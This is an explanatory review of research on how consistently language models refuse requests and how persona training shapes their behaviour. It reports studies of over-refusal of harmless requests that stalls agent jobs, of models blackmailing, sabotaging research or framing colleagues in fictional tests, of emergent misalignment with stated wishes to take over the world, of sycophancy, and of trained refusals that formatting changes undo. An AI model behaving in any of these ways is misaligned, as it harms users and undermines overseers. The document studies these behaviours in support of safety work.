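A refusal boundary is a range of requests over which an assistant's probability of refusing falls from nearly one to nearly zero. For example, an assistant may always explain how a padlock works and never help someone who says they plan to break into a neighbour's house. A request from someone who has lost the key to their own shed falls between these, and the assistant may help on some runs and refuse on others.

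Suppose an assistant refuses a particular request 90% of the time. If five people send that request, there is about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one of them will not be refused. Each of the five will probably assume the answer they got is the assistant's policy.

The region where a model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes helps is wider at higher temperatures, because random sampling then affects the outcome in more of the close cases. Changing the temperature doesn't move the middle of the region, where refusing and helping are equally likely.

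### How often the decision changes

Larsen (2026) measured how often chance changes whether a model refuses in *The Instability of Safety*, first posted in December 2025 and revised in October 2026. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 harmful requests 20 times, with five random seeds (numbers that initialize the random sampling) at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Another model labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, partial help or full help.

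The *flip rate* is the share of requests on which the label changed at least once in the 20 runs. Larsen also calculated a *stability index* for each request,

S = max(n_refuse, n_partial, n_full) / N,

which is the share of its N replies that have the most common label. For example, one request for a copyrighted passage led to ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones, so its index is 10/20, or 0.5. The index is 1 when all the labels agree, and it can't fall below a third.

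| Model | Flip rate | Average stability index | Share of replies that refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | .965 | 78.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | .938 | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | .944 | 79.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | .938 | 92.5% |

A model that refuses more often isn't necessarily more consistent. Qwen 3 8B had the highest refusal rate and the highest flip rate, while Gemma 3 12B had the lowest of both.

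A flip rate is hard to interpret without the number of runs. If a model refuses a request with probability p and otherwise helps, the chance of seeing both outcomes in n runs is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model makes the same decision on a request 99% of the time, the chance of at least one different decision is 5% over five runs and 18% over twenty. A flip rate of 18 to 28% therefore doesn't mean that a user has that chance of getting an unusual answer. A single reply from Llama 3.1 8B matched the most common label among the 20 replies about 92.5% of the time. Mixing four temperatures also adds variation that users wouldn't see in a product with a fixed temperature. Over five runs, the models changed their decision on 13 to 24% of requests at temperature 1 and on 5 to 12% at temperature zero.

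Stability varied widely by subject. Requests for copyrighted text had an average index of 0.568, and 89% of them fell below 0.8, Larsen's threshold for calling a request unstable. Requests about self-harm averaged 0.990, and none was unstable. Larsen suggests that training gives clear guidance about self-harm but not about whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful. These figures are rough because the study had only 15 self-harm requests and Larsen sorted the requests by keyword afterwards. But the 112 copyright requests probably account for most of the unstable ones, so the flip rate on "harmful requests" is less alarming than it sounds.

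A model can refuse consistently and still refuse badly. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) examined how 16 models refuse harmful requests. In about 40% of refusals about suicide and self-harm, the models criticised the request as wrong, although clinical guidance advises against judging people in distress.

### Disagreement between the judges

Some of the flips come from the judging model. Larsen had both Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku label about 35,000 replies from two of the models. The judges agreed on 89.1% of them, with a kappa of 0.62. In the most common disagreement, the Llama judge labeled a reply a refusal and Haiku labeled it partial help. The flip rate for Llama 3.1 8B was 32% using the Llama judge's labels and 27% using Haiku's. When Larsen kept only the replies on which both judges agreed, the flip rate for the two models together fell from 26.8% to 17.5%.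 Judge error can't be assumed to explain the whole drop, because this filter also removes replies that really were borderline.

Haiku also sometimes gave identical replies different labels. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests, and for nine of those requests Haiku didn't give all five replies the same label.

Partial help also accounts for many of the flips. The average flip rate across the four models falls from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial help counts as help, and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal. The drop to 11.4% means that on more than half of the requests where the label changed, the model switched between refusing and partly helping but never helped fully.

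### Current large models

Larsen's models are small by current standards, so leading assistants may behave differently. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) prepared for another experiment by sending 7,664 requests once to each of six commercial models in August 2026. Whenever a model refused a request outside the clearly harmful group, Jordan sent that model the same request four more times. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a mix of refusals and answers in the retries for 1.9% of these requests, compared with 10.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

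The two studies aren't comparable, even though these percentages look better than Larsen's. Four retries miss a lot of inconsistency, since a model that refuses a request 90% of the time will both refuse and answer in only 34% of sets of four. Jordan also didn't retry requests that a model happened to answer the first time. The results therefore can't show that large models are steadier than small ones, but they do show that chance still decides some refusals in current leading models, and that it may matter much less in some models than in others.

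### Refusals of harmless requests

The boundary region also includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program. XSTest, the first benchmark for wrongful refusals of such requests, has 250 safe prompts, and a later one, OR-Bench, has 80,000. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reports that OR-Bench compared 32 models and found that the safer ones also tended to refuse more harmless requests. Jordan's tests suggest that wrongful refusals have become less common, because current models answer nearly everything in the older collections.

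Specialists still run into the problem. Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models research tasks in sets of three that differed only in the protein involved: an ordinary human protein, one from a dangerous microbe, or a "dual-use" protein, such as a toxin, that could be used for either research or harm. The models' refusal rates on the same 141 prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

Models that refused more often weren't necessarily better at telling benign tasks from dual-use ones. Grok 4.20 was the best at this but ranked seventh in how often it refused. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse than earlier versions of Opus at telling the two apart, and no better at catching the dual-use tasks. A biologist who had learned what the earlier versions would help with had to relearn it for Opus 4.7.

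Unnecessary refusals do more harm when a model works as an agent, because one refusal can stop the whole job. If the model has a 2% chance of wrongly refusing at each of 30 steps, about 45% of jobs will stall.

Weidener and colleagues also tried four other system prompts on five of the models. The refusal rates of the two Anthropic models changed by at most 7 percentage points, while those of the other three changed by 27 to 87 points. The researchers think Anthropic's refusals come from the software around the model, because the judges attributed 99.8% of them to the same reason. This is weak evidence, since training could also teach a model to refuse in one fixed way. Also, if a model refuses most requests under every system prompt, its refusal rate can't vary much.

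Even a separate filter can react to details that shouldn't matter. In *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 refused 44% of requests that contained forty harmless digits separated by spaces, and none when the same digits had no spaces. The refusals carried a cybersecurity label, and the pattern suggests they came from a check on the prompt. Four more sets of tests in November produced no refusals, so the rule may have changed before many users could notice it.

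### How much depends on the reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and the same request can lead to different reasoning each time. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested how much this affects refusals. For each of 2,446 prompts, four open models each produced five chains of reasoning and then five replies from each chain. A judging model scored the replies from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full help. The researchers then compared the standard deviation of all 25 scores with the average standard deviation among replies that shared a chain of reasoning.

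| Model | All replies to a prompt | Replies that share the same reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | .230 | .118 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | .212 | .108 |
| Qwen3-8B | .105 | .065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | .045 | .003 |

Part of this drop would appear even if the reasoning had no effect. Suppose one reply in 25 scores 1 by chance and the rest score 0. The standard deviation of all 25 is about 0.20, but if they are split into five groups of five, four groups have a standard deviation of 0 and the fifth has 0.40, so the average within groups is 0.08. The halving in the DeepSeek models may therefore overstate the effect of reasoning. The drop in GPT-OSS-20B, to a fifteenth of its original size, is too large to explain this way.

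In one example, researchers asked GPT-OSS-20B for a social-media post arguing for a ban on surrogacy. Two of the five chains of reasoning led to a post and three to a refusal. When the researchers generated ten replies from each chain, the outcome hardly varied within a chain.

Yamaguchi and colleagues also studied when the decision forms, using prompts where the outcome depended heavily on the model's reasoning. In one DeepSeek model, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined the outcome, and first sentences with almost the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes. GPT-OSS-20B reached its decision more gradually. The DeepSeek model was trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning, and the researchers suggest that it may have learned the form of deliberation without its full function. GPT-OSS-20B is also larger than the DeepSeek model, so the difference may have other causes.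 The researchers did not test any leading commercial models.

This kind of instability is hard for users to learn, because the outcome depends on reasoning that isn't in their request and that they often can't see. A person whose surrogacy request is refused may conclude that the model avoids the subject, when another run would have produced the post. Developers can address the problem more easily, since they can read the reasoning and train the model to reach the same decision even when its reasoning differs.

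### Making refusals steadier

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a method intended to make refusals more consistent without retraining the model. It is for products that run at a high temperature to get more varied text, because the high temperature also makes refusals less reliable. The software first has the model begin a reply at temperature zero. If the opening matches one of the phrases on a list of the model's typical refusals, the model finishes that reply and the user receives it. Otherwise, the software discards the opening and generates a reply at the high temperature.

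The researchers tested seven open models at temperature 2 on requests the models had refused at temperature zero. The models refused 91.9% of the time without the method and 98.3% with it. The gain is larger when counted by request. The method reduced the share of requests that got at least one answer other than a refusal in ten tries from 15–38% to 2–12%. Most of the refusals missed by the detection software opened with wording that wasn't on its list.

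The check slowed replies to other requests by only 2 to 4%. A more serious drawback is that the method preserves mistaken refusals as well as justified ones, so a harmless request that would sometimes have got an answer now gets a refusal almost every time. The method also improves only sampling stability, so if rewording a request changes the reply at temperature zero, the user still sees that change. A request that the model answers at temperature zero can still get an occasional refusal, because the software then samples as usual.

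Even so, a mistaken refusal that happens every time is, like any consistent fault, easier to notice and correct than an occasional one.

### From refusals to partial answers

In August 2025, OpenAI changed how its models handle borderline requests. It had trained earlier models to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either help fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is brittle. An earlier model, o3, fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks in one wording but refused it in another, although both asked for the same information.

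Their alternative, *safe completion*, focuses on whether the answer is safe instead of whether the request looks acceptable. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a general answer without the dangerous details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests something else. In the later part of training, each reply earns a reward of

r = h × s,

where h is its helpfulness and s is how well it follows the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. A refusal can earn some helpfulness by offering a useful alternative. Suppose a full answer to a borderline question has h = 1 and s = 0.2, a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a general overview has h = 0.6 and s = 0.9. Their rewards are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.54, so training favours the overview. If a user clearly states an intention to do harm, however, OpenAI's policy still calls for a refusal.

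The researchers trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers judged 90% of the safe-completion model's replies to be safe, compared with 87% for the other model, and found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with the safe-completion method, also beat o3 on both measures, though those two models differ in many other ways. These results concern average safety and helpfulness, so they don't show whether the same request gets the same answer more often.

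Models from developers other than OpenAI also give partial answers. In Weidener and colleagues' study, nine of 18 leading models showed a pattern of hedging but helping on dual-use tasks. Li and colleagues found that 39% of refusals included substantial safer help, such as information or resources. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a way to add explanations and constructive alternatives to a model's refusals without changing which requests it refuses.

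### Whether graded answers are easier to learn

Partial answers could make an assistant easier to predict near the boundary. Suppose a full answer to some question contains ten details, five of them sensitive. An assistant that either answers fully or refuses might give all ten half the time and none otherwise, so a user who forecasts five will be off by five every time. If another assistant always gives the five harmless details, the same forecast is always right. Small changes in wording would also affect the user much less if they took the second assistant from five details to four than if they took the first from ten to none.

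The advantage disappears if the user needs one particular detail. A pest-control trainee may need to know the concentration at which a fumigant becomes dangerous. Knowing that the assistant usually gives a general answer doesn't tell the trainee whether it will include that figure. If it leaves the figure out without saying so, the trainee may think the answer is complete, whereas a flat refusal at least shows that something is missing. GPT-5's reply to the fireworks question avoids this problem by listing the details it won't give and suggesting that professionals get them from the manufacturer.

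A specific reason can also help people predict how the model will handle the next request. Users can infer roughly where the boundary is from "I leave out exact quantities", but they learn less from "this would be harmful". Of the refusals that Li and colleagues examined, 70% gave an ethical or legal reason, 6% cited the model's own rules, and 23% gave no reason. Even a specific reason helps only if the model's behavior matches it, and often it doesn't.

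How a model refuses is probably easier to learn than whether it will refuse. When Li and colleagues collected replies to 138 of their prompts a second time, 13 models apologised, criticised and offered alternatives about as often as before (correlation .975). These rates are averages over many replies, so any single refusal may be less predictable. The manner of refusal also changes between model versions. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, compared with at most 4% for those from early 2026.

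Graded answers are harder to measure, so developers and testers may find it harder to tell users what to expect. Larsen's judges disagreed most about where refusal ends and partial help begins. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), some replies to dangerous requests gave no dangerous help and directed people to support services, but a classifier counted them as engaging with the requests. Li and colleagues would have counted them as refusals.

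OpenAI's reviewers rated the answers for safety and helpfulness, but not for predictability. Researchers could compare learnability by having people use both kinds of assistant for a while and then predict which details each would give in response to new requests. The graded assistant would probably be easier to predict for people who want a general explanation, but it might be harder for specialists who need exact figures, unless it consistently tells them what it has left out.

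## How persona training shapes behaviour

Persona training aims to give a model a character that shows in nearly everything it does, whereas safe-completion training changes how it handles one kind of request. Leading developers don't publish their full methods, so in *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built an open version and released its code, data and trained models. They gave eleven characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and a deliberately malicious one, to each of three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B).

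### From a description to a trained character

The method starts with a person writing roughly ten first-person statements for each character. Maiya and colleagues call this list a constitution. The humorous character's constitution includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

Next, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the constitution in its system prompt and answers a set of prompts in character. The small model answers the same prompts without the constitution. Each prompt x now has an in-character answer y⁺ and an ordinary answer y⁻, and training makes y⁺ more likely relative to y⁻. The core of the quantity it minimises is

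−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x))]),

where π is the probability that the model now gives an answer, π₀ is the probability before training, β is a constant (0.1 here) and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ). At the start both ratios are 1, so the quantity is log 2, or about 0.69. It falls as the in-character answer gains on the ordinary one. After this step, which the researchers call distillation, the model answers in character with no constitution in its prompt.

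In the last step, introspection, the model writes about itself and then trains on what it wrote. It answers ten prompts a thousand times each, including a request for a long Wikipedia-style biography, and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. These texts add details that are not in the constitution. The nonchalant version of Llama, for example, wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". A developer who wants a predictable character has reason to read such texts before training on them, since the model may add traits that nobody chose.

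Persona training changes the model's manner more than the content of its answers. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama said it couldn't help. The sarcastic version joked that the user must be planning to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, and the loving one gently suggested healthier approaches, but both still declined. A user could quickly learn to recognise either character without learning anything new about which requests it refuses.

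### Letting the model choose its manner

Maiya and colleagues didn't trust models' descriptions of themselves, so they measured *revealed preferences*, meaning preferences inferred from choices. A system prompt named two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told the model to adopt one without saying which. The model then answered an ordinary user's question, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait it had adopted. From 25,000 such choices among about 150 traits, the researchers calculated Elo scores, the ratings that chess players use. If traits A and B have scores R_A and R_B, the model picks A with probability

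1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

The model picks the higher-scoring trait 57% of the time when the gap is 50 points and 91% of the time when it is 400 points.

Persona training spread the scores much further apart, so the models' choices became more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. The models also became more alike. The average correlation between their trait rankings rose from .44 before training to .87 after all three had received the loving character. Traits opposed to the chosen character also scored lower, although the constitutions mostly described what the character should be, not what it should avoid.

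GLM 4.5 Air both demonstrated the characters and judged the results, which may have made the training look more successful than it was. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend human raters. The test also covers only styles of interaction that a single word can describe. A model that nearly always chooses to be supportive may still vary from run to run in whether it warns a user about a bad investment.

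### Trained, prompted and steered characters

Developers can give a model a character more simply by describing it in the system prompt or by using *activation steering*, which adds a direction representing a trait such as sarcasm to the model's internal activations while it writes. To compare the methods, the researchers collected answers to 500 prompts from models in each of the eleven characters and trained a classifier to recognise the character from the answer. They then added instructions meant to break the character, such as telling the model to ignore any role-play and respond in a way true to its real identity.

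Characters set by a system prompt often reverted to the usual helpful assistant. Steering was much more robust in Llama and Gemma but performed poorly in Qwen. Trained characters were the most robust on average, and the full method did better than distillation alone.

In a harder test, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation, and the trained model wrote the next one after the user said "Tell me more". That first reply pulled the trained model back towards its old manner. The table shows how well the classifier still recognised the character, measured by F1 score, where 1 means no mistakes.

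| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | .79 | .66 | .84 |
| Distillation and introspection | .95 | .86 | .95 |

The trained characters were also more coherent. GLM 4.5 Air rated their answers above steered ones in 78 to 94% of comparisons, depending on the model. One steered sarcastic answer about vaccines turned into a long string of hyphenated capitals. The trained characters beat prompted ones about 90% of the time in Llama and Qwen but only 57% in Gemma, which is close to even given the margin of error.

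These results are good evidence that training makes a character's *voice* steadier. But the classifier could recognise a sarcastic or poetic answer by its wording alone, so a model could score highly without making the same decisions. Training may also have had unintended effects. Maiya and colleagues report little effect on general ability except in the malicious character, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 54.7% to about 47% with the loving character and 48% with one devoted to human flourishing.

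### Why a small amount of training might change a whole character

Persona training would be hopeless if developers had to teach each habit separately. The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues offers a reason why they may not have to. In their view, post-training selects and refines one of the many characters that a model has learned from text, so each training example works as evidence about who the Assistant is. For a prompt x and a reply y, the question to ask is what sort of character would say y in response to x. In terms of probability,

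P(character | example) ∝ P(example | character) × P(character).

Suppose a model assigns 99% probability to the persona of an honest programmer and 1% to that of a saboteur. The honest programmer slips a security flaw into code in one task out of a thousand, and the saboteur in nine out of ten. A single example of code with such a flaw raises the saboteur's probability to 90%. The saboteur would also lie and scheme, so the model's behaviour should get worse even in conversations unrelated to code.

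Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which developers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The model's outputs then included wishes to harm people or take over the world, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Harmless training can also change behaviour outside the trained task. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also produced the claim that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century.

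The most persuasive evidence for this reading comes from changing the user's request while keeping the code the same. If the user explicitly asks for insecure code, training on the same flawed programs no longer makes the model broadly malicious. In the example above, an honest programmer would comply with such a request about as often as a saboteur, so the reply is not evidence of which one wrote it. This difference is hard to explain if bad code simply damages the model.

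A study of GPT-4o also found an internal feature that controlled how misaligned the model became. The feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, which suggests that training had strengthened a character the model had already learned. But a feature for harmful language in general would also respond to villains' quotations, so narrow training might instead strengthen a broad tendency towards harm, without selecting a particular character. The practical consequence for users is much the same under either reading, because training on one task can change the model's behaviour on tasks they thought they understood.

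Researchers also disagree about whether the Assistant's character is all there is to understand. Marks and colleagues set out a range of views:

- On the *operating system* view, the network only runs the character, much as a computer runs a program, so anyone who understood the character would understand the assistant.
- On the *shoggoth* view, named after a fictional monster, the network has alien goals of its own and wears the character as a mask.
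- On the *router* view, a simple mechanism chooses among several characters. Users would then have to learn when each one appears.

Some evidence counts against the shoggoth view. Without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 treated a request for a poem about cats as a line in a data file and continued the file, as a base model might. Other evidence is hard to explain on the simplest operating system view. In one test, a *user's* message said that a coin flip would decide between a harmless probability problem and a plan to poison a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked to continue the user's text, made the coin land on the harmless task 88% of the time and on the poisoning plan 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal odds, so the trained preference had affected text outside the Assistant's own turns. Marks and colleagues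 don't think such observations settle the matter.

Some habits don't seem to belong to any character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "no" to such questions. This is the kind of response bias found in questionnaires, and a constitution about warmth or curiosity probably wouldn't change it.

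### How far the character carries over

If training selects a character, good conduct in one setting should carry over to very different ones. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) tested this on older Claude models at Anthropic. The main tests put the model in charge of a task in a fictional company and gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague. Claude Sonnet 4 did something like this in 22% of cases.

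The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but this reduced the rate of bad behaviour only to 15%. They then produced new replies that also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, and the rate fell to 3%, or about 1% with more data. But this direct training did little to improve the model's behaviour on a separate, broader audit. It is also risky because it removes the behaviour that testers were looking for and may leave its cause in place.

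A much less similar dataset worked better. In it, a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, with no tools and no decision of its own to make. Training on this advice also brought the rate to about 1%, with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model did best on the broader audit. But the rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution.

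Training models on a large set of documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced their rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories was about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and training makes the ones that score well more likely.

The character still depended on details that shouldn't matter. In the research-sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story wasn't named Claude. After training on the constitution, models also answered differently depending on whether they were asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think, and this was true even of Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't fully identify with the character it has learned about.

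Other researchers at Anthropic are less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement comes from a statement of research priorities, so it carries less weight than an experiment would. It is still compatible with Kutasov's results, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many methods to find ones that generalized, and the most obvious method failed.

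Results from OpenAI are also mixed. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for showing beneficial traits in realistic situations. Its behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including ones outside the training domains, and the gains persisted when users tried to undermine them. Training on documents was less successful. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about badly behaved AIs made a model behave worse in settings close to those documents, but that the effect tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason at length. In more realistic tests, models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored about the same as models trained on documents about badly behaved ones.

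Differences in later training may explain part of the disagreement. The reinforcement learning in Kutasov's experiment targeted harmlessness, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents, whereas training in reasoning would not necessarily do so. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) also found that the two stages interact. Two models with identical final training could adopt different values, depending on which description of good conduct they had been trained on beforehand.

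### A character from the start of training

Minder and colleagues think developers introduce an assistant's character too late in training. From the start of one model's pre-training, they inserted short reflections into about a tenth of the documents. These reflections, based on a constitution, commented on web pages in the first person, as the model's future character. For comparison, they trained other models with the same reflections only near the end of pre-training, or with none. All the models then had the same post-training.

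Starting the training early affected decisions in moral dilemmas that it hadn't covered. Among models with 3 billion parameters, the early version chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the late version. The gap was only about 4 points in smaller models with less training. The early models also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among their values, while the others favoured learning and creativity. The researchers inferred these choices from the probabilities the models gave each option, because such small models often hedge or refuse when they answer freely.

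The benefit depended on post-training that matched the character. With ordinary post-training data, the model still had the character as one of many but didn't use it as the Assistant, and most of the gain in the dilemmas disappeared. Minder and colleagues call the necessary link between the character and the Assistant *persona binding*.

They also tested how easily the trained behaviour could be undone. In one test they changed only the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which is formatting with no bearing on the request. The models' values barely changed, but their resistance to harmful requests fell sharply. Further training on chemistry lessons had a similar effect, raising the share of harmful requests that succeeded from about 2% to between 20 and 60%. The early models made worse choices in the dilemmas than before but kept their lead. Adding one example of the original safety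 data for every twenty chemistry lessons restored the refusals.

The same model can have fairly steady priorities but fragile refusals. A user who had seen it weigh truthfulness sensibly in a hundred dilemmas would still have little basis for predicting what it would refuse after an update.

### Characters assigned in a prompt

Users and companies often give an already trained assistant another character, such as a patient tutor or a blunt reviewer, and its decisions may change with the role. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured how post-training affects this sensitivity. They compared seven open models before and after post-training, using questions with two possible answers, A and B. For each question and assigned character they calculated the log odds,

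z = log P(A) − log P(B),

and recorded how much z changed when they altered one of 57 attributes, such as the character's tolerance for risk.

After training, the average effect ranged from 0.76 to 4.96 times its original size, depending on the model. For example, if a model is evenly split between A and B, and a bolder character adds 0.5 to its log odds of picking A, it picks A 62% of the time. That becomes 59% if training shrinks the effect to 0.76 times its original size, and 92% if training multiplies it by 4.96.

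Post-training doesn't reliably make models less sensitive to assigned characters, and it can make them more sensitive. Some of the increase may only mean that the trained models are more confident in general, which enlarges every difference in log odds. But confidence can't explain all of it, because the changes were uneven. In OLMo-3, the first stage of post-training strengthened the effect of the assigned attribute in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three kinds of task.

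A trait's effect also depended on the rest of the prompt. In all six models tested, rewording the prompt changed the pattern of effects enough that new measurements gave better predictions than rescaled old ones. Before post-training, a trait inside a long personal profile had only 2 to 10% of the effect it had alone. These results come from forced choices by models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had general post-training not aimed at a particular character.

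Some training does reduce a model's sensitivity to the character it is assigned. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) studied this in *PerMix-RLVR* using mathematics problems, where the character ought to make no difference to the answer. They gave models 16 characters, from scientific experts to people in various jobs, and divided the accuracy with the worst character by the accuracy with the best, so a score of 1 means that the character makes no difference. They trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B on simple arithmetic problems in several different ways, then tested the resulting models on harder problems.

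| Further training | Accuracy, worst character | Accuracy, best character | Stability score | Staying in character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 46.0% | .619 | 3.19 |
| Imitating worked solutions | 30.3% | 37.2% | .805 | 2.53 |
| Rewards for correct answers | 34.0% | 49.6% | .675 | 3.06 |
| Rewards for correct answers, with assigned characters | 41.0% | 48.6% | .818 | 3.41 |

(The researchers ran each test five times, which is probably why the stability scores differ slightly from the ratio of the two accuracies.)

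Rewarding correct answers made the model only a little steadier, and slightly less steady on easy programming tasks, where its stability score fell from .741 to .721. Training it to imitate worked solutions raised the score far more, but mainly because the model did worse with its best characters. The large improvement came when the researchers also put a randomly chosen character in the prompt during training. None of these characters appeared in the test.

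Their mathematical model suggests why this works. If a character initially solves a share μ of problems, ideal training raises the share to

kμ / (kμ + 1 − μ),

where k is larger the more strongly training favours correct answers. With k = 10, a character that solved 30% of problems would solve 81%, and one that solved 50% would solve 91%. The ratio between them rises from .60 to .89, because the weaker character has more room to improve. The model that trained with assigned characters also stayed in character better on a role-playing test, so it didn't become steady by ignoring the role.

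### When persona training reduces variation

Persona training makes a behaviour more consistent between runs when it pushes the probability of that behaviour close to 0 or 1, but partial training can make the behaviour harder to predict than it was before. Suppose an agent asks before deleting files 5% of the time, and training in a considerate character raises this to 50%. The agent is now safer, but the variance between runs, p(1 − p), where p is the probability of asking, has grown from about 0.05 to 0.25. It returns to about 0.05 only when the agent asks 95% of the time.

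Kutasov's best results meet this threshold. When misconduct occurred in 22% of cases, the average variation between reruns could have been as high as 0.17, but at 1% it can't exceed 0.01. The blackmail rate of 19% after training on documents and stories still allows a good deal of chance variation.

How consistently a model behaves when prompts are reworded seems to depend more on what varied during training. Oh's model became less sensitive to new characters after training with many others. Kutasov and colleagues got a small but significant improvement in unfamiliar scenarios by adding more varied system prompts and tool descriptions to their training conversations, even though the model never needed the tools. By contrast, the refusals in Minder's models failed when the formatting changed. The advice on ethical dilemmas is an exception, since it improved behaviour in situations quite unlike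 the training conversations, perhaps because it taught reasons that apply in both.

We know the least about how persona training affects everyday working habits. None of these experiments tested whether it changes how often an agent asks before deleting files when the same task is rerun or reworded. Most of the eleven constitutions would also give a model little guidance on this. An agent could keep a recognisably sarcastic or poetic voice and still ask on some days but not on others.

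## Whether a steady persona can hide unsteady behaviour

An assistant that always sounds the same but behaves inconsistently could mislead its user more than one with no recognisable character. A persona *hides* unsteady behaviour if it makes the assistant's tone and self-description more uniform while its decisions keep varying, so that users become confident in wrong expectations.

Suppose a coding agent asks before a random 70% of deletions. A user who has noticed this forecasts 70% and gets an expected Brier score of 0.21, as with the coin-flipping assistant. The developer then trains the agent to have a careful, considerate character. It still asks 70% of the time, but it now writes like someone who double-checks everything, so the user raises the forecast to 95%. The expected score worsens to 0.25² + 0.21, or about 0.27.

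The new forecast also changes what the user does. As before, when the agent deletes something without asking, the user loses an hour of work on average, and a backup takes five minutes. A user who thinks the agent skips the question 30% of the time expects to lose 18 minutes per job, and so makes the backup. A user who thinks it skips the question 5% of the time expects to lose three minutes, and so doesn't. Because the agent still skips the question 30% of the time, this second user loses 18 minutes per job on average instead of spending five on a backup.

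If the careful-sounding agent never asked, its user would notice within a job or two. It is harder to notice that an agent asks only most of the time, because most jobs confirm the false impression that it always asks.

### Statements and conduct in separate conversations

Kocielnik and colleagues found that models' answers to questions about specific behaviours predicted their conduct better than answers to Big Five questions did. They also tested whether the answers still predicted conduct when the task came in a new conversation. They gave 11 models four tasks. Two were the card game and the moral dilemmas that Han and colleagues had used to measure risk-taking and sycophancy. The third, on honesty, compared models' confidence in their factual answers with their accuracy and asked for their confidence again on review. The fourth tested for stereotypes in how models matched social groups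 with words.

The models also answered questions about the behaviour in each task, such as whether they intended to turn cards over carefully. Each questionnaire had two opposite versions, for example one about avoiding losses and one about seeking gains. With three temperatures, three random seeds and three system prompts, this made 54 runs per model and task. The researchers correlated statements with behaviour across these runs, first with both in the same conversation and then with each in a separate one. The last two columns of the table show how closely the statements and the behaviour each matched between the two arrangements.

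| Task | Link in the same conversation | Link across conversations | Match between statements | Match between behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .81 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .59 | −.02 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 | .23 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .52 | .98 |

Sycophancy comes closest to being a case where a steady persona hides unsteady behaviour. The models described themselves in much the same way in both arrangements, but how often they gave in under one was no guide to how often they gave in under the other. The behaviour was not simply random, since the match for Qwen3 235B was −.96 and chance would give a value near zero. Questions about deferring to others or judging independently seem to have worked as instructions while they remained in the conversation. A tester who asks a model about sycophancy and then tests it in the same conversation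 is therefore partly measuring the effect of the questions.

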